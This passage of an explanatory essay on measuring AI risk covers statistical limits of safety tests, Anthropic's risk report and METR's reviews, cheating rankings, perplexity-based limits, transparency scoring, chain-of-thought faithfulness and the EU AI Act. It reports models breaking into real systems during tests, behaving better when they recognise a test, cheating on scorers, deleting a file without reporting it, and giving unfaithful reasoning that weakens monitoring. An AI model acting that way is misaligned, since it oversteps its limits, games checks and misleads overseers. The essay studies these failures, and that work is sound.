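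Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new version drops the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when the science is this immature, but a guardrail is supposed to limit what a company can decide under pressure.

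### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a company did adopt the limit of 1 in 1,000. Its testers send 3,000 dangerous requests, and the safeguards stop every one. The true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. If each request has a chance p of getting through, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the test can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean result 5% of the time:

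(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials, all without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 1 in 630. A/B tests of chatbot updates also detect rare harms poorly, but there a company can wait for more cases and reverse the update, which it can't do when the harm must not happen even once.

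The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 requests are 30 ideas reworded 100 times each, the test may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 10.

It is harder to make tests resemble real misuse, because people who want to misuse a model don't send a random sample of requests. They keep trying until something works. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the testing company Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 competition in which people tried to bypass the safeguards of 24 models. The most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 500 would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

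A rate can be misleading even when it is based on a very large number of trials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the simulation. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth case was in transcripts that the search had missed.

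The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000. The smaller rate is weak evidence of how Claude behaves when it can do damage, because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Both rates are also correct only if the search caught every case.

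### Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the fullest public attempt to argue that a frontier company's models are safe enough. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* outlines the three kinds of catastrophic risk the report covers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

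No single test supports that rating. Anthropic builds it from a series of claims, of which these are the main ones:

- The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
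- Missed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is unlikely to do much harm.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would have a fair chance of stopping it.

Anthropic gives four reasons for the third claim: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of how they behave. It judges the conclusion "very unlikely" to be wrong, although it says some of these reasons alone make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

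Several pieces of moderate evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of the four reasons divides the odds by three. The odds fall to 1 to 81, a chance of just over 1%. But if all four reasons depend on models behaving the same way whether or not anyone is watching, they could all fail together. In the worst case, they are worth no more than one reason, and the chance is 25%.

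### METR's review

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged it most likely that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

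They had two main reasons for this. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so a reassuring result from those methods was weak evidence. They had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's argument relies heavily on monitoring to catch whatever the tests miss.

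Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument for a model's safety: that it can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. METR's agreement rests mostly on the first. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and it is becoming harder to check. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research are already saturated, so they can no longer measure how close a model is to a dangerous level.

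The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. They say it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. They objected that Anthropic's evidence could not rule out dangerous misalignment in the models, though they did not find any.

METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. An outside reviewer that repeatedly accepts a conclusion but doubts the argument for it is relying on its own general knowledge of the models, which may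 not remain reliable as they improve.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control, and companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to publish more evidence, in enough detail for other scientists to draw their own conclusions; otherwise, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's.

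### When a model recognises a test

In its own report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

A security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows how hard the results can be to interpret. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

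The institute later replayed the most serious case, in which the model had attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A safety test that only asks models what they think of an action would therefore have missed the problem.

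Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also more often described the scenario as a test. The lower attack rate may reflect better behaviour or better detection of tests. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the runs it does not identify as tests and never in the runs it does. If it identifies 10% of tests, the measured attack rate is 18%. If its successor identifies 60%, the measured rate falls to 8%, even though both models would attack equally often in real use.

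Testers can separately count the runs in which a model mentions being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic scenarios help, although the AISI case shows the danger of adding realism by connecting them to the real internet. Evaluation awareness also weakens the rule of three. If a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests, only the other 300 show how it acts when it doesn't recognise a test, and 300 clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 100.

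### Ranking models by how often they cheat

Some misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, is common enough to measure with far fewer tests. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to satisfy whatever checks the result, for example by tampering with the scoring program instead of doing the work. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Cheating also affects capability thresholds, because a model that passes a hard task by cheating can appear to have an ability it lacks.

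On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched a ranking of 20 models by how often they cheat when working as agents. The score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

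| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, so someone choosing a model to work unsupervised on similar tasks has good reason to prefer one near the top of the ranking. Differences between neighbouring models mean much less. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the small number of scenarios limits the precision of any score, because five repeats of a scenario are not five independent trials.

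The figures also apply to particular models, not to companies, and Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Because Google redirects requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, some customers may now be using the model at the bottom of the ranking without having chosen it.

A model's cheating score does not indicate how it handles other dangers. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Cheating scores also depend on how well the testers recognise cheating. NIST warns that its own cheating figures show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model.

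Working in a group can also change a model's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate was 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. An agent that rarely cheats when tested alone may therefore cheat often in a team. Faisal writes that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer.

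Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Its ranking is still useful because it applies the same test to many companies' models, unlike a company's own risk report.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's framework also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Faster research could leave less time to build safeguards against other risks. The threshold applies if the company observes a large enough speed-up or expects one.

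METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the same day, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

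Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. The two accounts may be compatible, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure and perhaps the easiest to speed up. Research as a whole may have accelerated less.

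A threshold that responds to expectations gives a company more time to prepare for the next model than one that requires several months of measured faster progress. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could adjust its forecast, and only its own staff would know whether the adjustment was reasonable. Even the measurements are hard to check in this case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up.

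### Limiting AI by perplexity

Another weakness of company thresholds is that each company measures itself in its own way. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested measure, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

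A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then over n words

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity, and a model that fell below it would need extra safeguards.

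Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training by reward).

These objections are all cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. Perplexity may track ability well while nobody has a reason to influence it. A binding limit gives every company such a reason, and companies can respond in two ways. One is to change the number without changing the model's abilities. If a company halved the probability of each word in the example and spread the rest thinly over thousands of other words, the perplexity would double from 4 to 8, but the model's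 first choice of word would usually stay the same.

The other way is to change a model's abilities without changing the number. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous agent. No one would have to cheat, because researchers would put their effort where the limit didn't apply. Something similar happened with GPT-4o once OpenAI trained it on thumbs-up ratings.

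The most serious of the three objections is that the limit pushes companies towards reinforcement learning, which could make the limit worse than having none. Faisal describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a run of incidents in 2026. With only a perplexity limit, they would have an incentive to speed it up again.

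There is still a good argument for a shared measure, even one that everyone knows is imperfect. If each company uses its own tests, all of them can honestly report that they are within their limits while the most capable models keep improving. It is hard for a company to slow down if it can't tell whether its competitors are slowing down too. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and companies can compare results if they use the same text and count it in the same units. It also keeps changing as models improve, whereas many task-based tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. Crossing a limit would only require a company to show that its safeguards are adequate, so the measure can be an inexact guide to danger as long as it prompts that check early enough.

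Cotra likewise argues that reducing the risk of losing control of AI will probably require shared technical standards enforced across the industry. A standard based on perplexity would need at least one more limit, on how well models carry out long tasks, so that companies couldn't avoid the check by shifting effort into reinforcement learning. Outside evaluators could choose new text for each test and measure perplexity on the model the company actually uses, which would make it harder to submit an altered version. Companies could still look for abilities that neither limit covers, and evaluators would have to add new tests in response.

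## Transparency: scoring what companies disclose and what models explain

Outsiders can judge a company's safety claims only if they can see the evidence, and Anthropic showed METR examples that it kept from the public. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. "Transparency" can also mean whether a system can explain a particular output, such as why it rejected a loan application. Either kind of transparency can exist without the other. A company might publish everything about how it built a model and still not know why the model gave a certain answer. A chatbot can also generate a reason for everything it writes, even if its developer publishes nothing.

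### How the index works

The main measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself and its release; and 36 concern how people use it and how the company handles misuse. Each indicator has a question, notes on what earns the point and an example of a sufficient answer. Every point counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing a change log as for publishing the results of risk tests.

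The team contacted 23 companies, and seven prepared their own reports. For six others, the team compiled reports from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

Companies could contest their scores before publication. On average, a company clarified or corrected its answers on about 19 indicators, which raised its score by 9.7 points, from about 31 to 41. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the index. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the others, although companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general.

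Some companies object to the disclosures themselves. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic said the information requested by 27 indicators was proprietary. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into its model, which shows that such disclosure is possible. But IBM said its model cost only $10 million, and a company at the frontier may have more to lose. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and say these did not affect the scoring.

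### The fall from 58 to 41

Scores in the 2025 edition ranged from 14, for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. Companies earned only 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on the environmental impact of training.

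The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The team announced the latest figure under the title *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, though it noted that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted and only nine were the same. Some had become stricter. For example, a vague description of what a model can do used to earn a point, but a company now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

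The mix of companies also changed, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, and the stricter indicators may account for some of that. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is also hard to interpret, because 2024 was the first year companies submitted their own reports.

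The facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Neither company disclosed the equivalent fact in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies seem to have become less open, but the 17-point drop does not measure how much.

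### What a point certifies

One indicator, whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, concerns guardrail metrics directly. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM tests its models on AttaQ, a set of prompts covering seven kinds of harm, such as violence and leaks of personal information. Higher scores are better, and IBM holds back any model that averages less than 0.8. One of its Granite 3.0 models scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in the seven categories, with an average of 0.85.

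IBM earned the point for publishing this rule, whether or not 0.8 is strict enough. Under the rule, a model could score 0.95 in six categories and zero for leaks of personal information and still pass with an average of 0.81. A company can also earn the point by disclosing that it doesn't use explicit risk thresholds. This makes sense for an index of openness, but it means two companies can get the same point when only one has a guardrail.

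The scoring is lenient elsewhere too. Another indicator covers how much a company's safety training reduced the model's risks. IBM got the point for explaining that it had not measured the risks before this training because the model was then unsuitable for the tests. In its answer on capabilities, IBM gave an AttaQ score of 8.15, which doesn't fit the scale it used for risks. The figure may be a typo or come from a different version of the test, but IBM got that point as well.

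A company could therefore score 100 by fully documenting a dangerous or biased model, much as a New York employer can comply with the city's hiring law by publishing a terrible impact ratio. A low score doesn't show that a model is unsafe either. The index also has no passing mark that triggers any action, so it is a metric but not a guardrail.

### Whether a stated reason is the real one

The index also awards a point if users can see a model's "intermediate tokens". For a reasoning model, these are its chain of thought, the steps it writes out before its answer. A company gets the point even if this text has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

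An explanation is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output. A manager who rejects an applicant because of their accent but cites a lack of experience has given a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Amsterdam's fraud model didn't have this problem, because staff could see what each input added to a score. A language model's explanation is more text from the same network, and it isn't guaranteed to describe the calculation that produced the answer.

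Researchers can't easily observe a language model's real reasons, so they usually change what the model is given and see how it responds. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two such methods from 2023. Turpin and colleagues put superficial cues in their prompts and found that models would follow a cue, then justify the answer on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short or inserted errors into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. This suggests that the written reasoning was not always needed, though a model might also have corrected an error without mentioning it.

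In 2025, Anthropic applied the first method to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They used six kinds of hint, including a user suggesting an answer and a prompt stating that the answer came from unauthorised access to a system. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers inferred that it had used the hint and checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged this. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

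The acknowledgement rate depends on which answers are included and what counts as an acknowledgement. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them and acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases. Its rate is 50 / 200 = 25%. The other 800 questions are excluded because there is no sign that the hint affected the answer. If 20 of the 200 switches came from run-to-run variation, the rate among real uses of the hint is 50 / 180, or 28%. If the model mentions the hint in passing in another 40 of the 200 cases, a lenient judge would count those too and put the rate at 90 / 200 = 45%.

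These figures apply to particular hints and models, and do not mean that 75% of Claude's explanations were false. Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids them by looking for inconsistencies on standard benchmarks. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. At least one argument is probably a rationalisation. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others on these tests, but not entirely faithful.

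### What the tests mean for monitoring

Companies that read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour need to know how much a model leaves out. Some evaluators, for example, count how often a model mentions that it is being tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time. If a model mentioned the tests it recognised at the same rate, and did so in 10% of runs, it would have recognised the test in 40% of runs. Nobody has shown that the two rates are the same, but the calculation shows why a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it didn't recognise one.

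There is a good argument that hint experiments understate how useful monitoring is. A model can copy a hinted answer without working through the problem, so it has little need to mention the hint. But planning a long cyberattack may require many written steps, and a monitor could spot the plan even if the model gave a false reason for it. This argument holds only if the task is too hard for the model to do without writing, which becomes less likely as models improve.

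*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability", since a model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. A lending model might truthfully cite an applicant's low income but leave out that their postcode also counted against them. According to research cited in the paper, monitorability varies sharply between model families. Other work it cites suggests that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer users see, a difference that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also examines. If so, a company that shows only the answer may be hiding the more faithful account of how the model reached it.

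A single faithfulness score for a model would therefore be misleading. *Lie to Me* describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning together. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites a deeper objection from Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), who argue that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. Passing a test shows only that this check found no problem, although failing one is good evidence that the explanation left something out.

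### Whether disclosure leads to correction

The usual argument for disclosure is that outsiders can find what a developer's own metrics miss. Obermeyer's study of the health-care cost score led to a better version, but the team needed patients' records, not just a published description of the score. In Amsterdam, the journalists found a disparity that the city had missed, but the city had already abandoned the model, so the finding came too late to correct it.

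The index has led to more disclosure. A separate study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures, some of them for the first time because of the index. The figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different groups of companies. It is also unclear whether any company's security improved.

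Published numbers let readers check a company's arithmetic. IBM reported that it trained one Granite model on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. Its energy figure of 757 megawatt-hours follows from the chip-hours. But 768 chips running for 120 days would total about 2.2 million chip-hours, so IBM apparently used them for less than 40% of that time. There may be a simple explanation, such as pauses in training, but readers can ask about the gap only because IBM published the chip count, the duration and the chip-hours.

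Many disclosures are hard to find. Wan and colleagues' AI agent found relevant information that their human team had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. The team were experts who spent weeks looking, so most customers and journalists will probably miss more.

Outsiders can easily find other disclosures but cannot verify them. The table shows how many of the 13 companies published test results, and how many released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests.

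| Type of test | Companies credited with publishing results | Companies whose tests outsiders can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 | 1 |
| Effect of safety measures | 3 | 0 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published any such results. The third company counted in the last row is IBM, which had explained why it had none.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them were in the model's training data with their answers. If the model gets all 200 right and 60% of the rest, it scores 68%, although its accuracy on new questions is only 60%. Readers can't correct the score without knowing the overlap.

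Grading disclosures more carefully solves only part of this problem. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework for the AI Act's Article 53(1)(d)*, propose 242 checks for grading these summaries. They grade usefulness separately from transparency and weight each check from 1 to 25 by how important they judge it to be. If a section had one check weighted 25 and one weighted 1, passing only the first would score 96%, and passing only the second would score 4%. The transparency index would give 50% in both cases.

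Blankvoort and colleagues assume for now that a summary's entries are correct unless the summary contradicts itself. A developer that left out an embarrassing data source could still get a top grade, as long as nothing else in the summary contradicted the omission.

Checking whether such statements are true requires information that companies keep private. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor could examine training data or internal test results without making them public. Other people's confidence in an audit will depend on what the auditors get to see. Guidehouse, for example, could not check the advertising totals that Meta gave it.

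## Metrics in law: the EU AI Act

Companies that disclose figures voluntarily can choose which ones to publish and whether to set limits. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, removes some of that freedom for "high-risk" systems. A company that sells one must choose metrics and limits in advance, test the system against them, declare how accurate it is and keep checking it after the sale. The Act gives almost no guidance on what the limits should be, and it lets the company choose the formula as well. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, prescribes a formula but sets no limit.

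A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, welfare eligibility and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices.

The duties for these systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I, but six days before the first date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. The law, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

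### What the articles require

The central duty is in *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission. Companies must test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". They can test throughout development, but they must test before anyone buys or uses the system. Setting the threshold beforehand should stop a company from getting a result of 72% and then deciding that 70% was good enough.

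The Act doesn't define "probabilistic thresholds". One sensible reading is a limit that allows for chance. Suppose a credit score must identify at least 75% of borrowers who will default, and the company wants 95% confidence that it does. If the score catches a share s of n defaulters in a test, the lowest plausible catch rate is roughly

s − 1.645 × √(s × (1 − s) / n).

Suppose a score passes only if the lowest plausible value of its true catch rate is at least 75%. A score that catches 312 of 400 defaulters (78%) fails, because its true catch rate could be as low as 74.6%. If it catches 78% of 1,600 defaulters, the lowest plausible rate is 76.3%, and it passes. A company that compared only the observed 78% with 75% would have passed the score both times, and Article 9 doesn't clearly rule that out.

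Article 10 of the Act (Council of the EU, 2024) requires companies to examine their data for biases that could endanger people, affect their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. Checking for some of them requires data on ethnicity, religion or health, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. The Act already let companies that sell high-risk systems use such data to check for bias and correct it in exceptional cases. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to sellers and users of other AI. The permission helps only where the data exist, however, and pymetrics lacked race data for most of its applicants.

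Articles 13 and 15 require a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions must declare the "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. One of the Act's explanatory recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, urges companies to communicate this information to their customers.

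Article 72 extends these checks past the sale. The company must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. Under Article 73, the company must report any "serious incident" to the national regulator. The term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The company usually has 15 days to report after it learns of the incident, or 10 if someone has died.

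The numbers in the Act's rules for high-risk systems mostly concern deadlines, record-keeping and fines. For example, companies must keep a system's logs for at least six months, and they can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups.

### A credit score from design to correction

Suppose a company sells a credit score to a bank. The Act calls the company the provider and the bank the deployer.

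The provider sets the 75% minimum for catching defaulters. It also decides that the share of reliable borrowers wrongly marked as high-risk may differ between women and men by at most 3 percentage points. Nobody outside the company has to approve either limit. The provider could have compared approval rates instead. As with Amsterdam's fraud model, a system can look fair on one measure and unfair on another.

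In tests on past loans, the score wrongly marks 12% of reliable women and 10% of reliable men as unreliable, so it passes. For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside inspector. Before using the score, the bank must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains.

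The bank then rejects everyone the score marks as high-risk. Nobody will learn whether those people would have repaid, so the provider can no longer calculate the gap it tested before the sale. Its monitoring plan instead divides the number of defaults among approved borrowers by the number the score predicted, and requires the result to stay between 0.8 and 1.2 for each sex. A year later, the bank's records show the following.

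| | Approved loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,000 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 |
| Men | 10,000 | 400 | 410 | 1.03 |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 800 | 690 | 0.86 |

The overall figure is within the limits, but the figure for women is not. Women defaulted 30% less often than the score predicted, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The score overstates their risk, so the bank has probably turned away some women who would have repaid.

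The provider could see this only because the bank shared its repayment records. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", so a careful provider would secure access to that data in the sales contract.

A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A gap this large would be hard to defend, although crossing the provider's own limit doesn't automatically break the rules. The provider finds that the score treats career breaks as a sign of risk, retrains the system without that input, repeats the original tests and sends the bank a new version. It must also make the first judgment on whether the error was a serious incident. It may have to report the error, because EU law prohibits sex discrimination in access to financial services.

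| Step | Who decides | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing metrics and limits | Provider | Regulator, on request |
| Checking data for bias | Provider | Regulator, on request |
| Testing before sale | Provider | Regulator, on request |
| Declaring accuracy | Provider | Bank and public |
| Assessing effects on rights | Bank | Regulator |
| Monitoring after sale | Provider, using the bank's data | Regulator, on request |
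| Correcting a breach | Provider, or the regulator if it steps in | Bank, and the regulator if the system poses a risk |
| Reporting a serious incident | Provider at first | Regulator |

The public can see the declared accuracy because the provider must file its instructions in an EU database, which is public for this kind of system. The provider doesn't have to publish the later figure of 0.70. If the bank rejects a woman, she can ask it to explain the score's role in the decision, but the explanation doesn't have to mention that the score overstated women's risk in general.

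### Standards and the presumption of conformity

A provider reading "an appropriate level of accuracy" can't tell whether 75% is enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they "translate legal requirements into technical specifications". Recognised European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. A joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI Act's standards.

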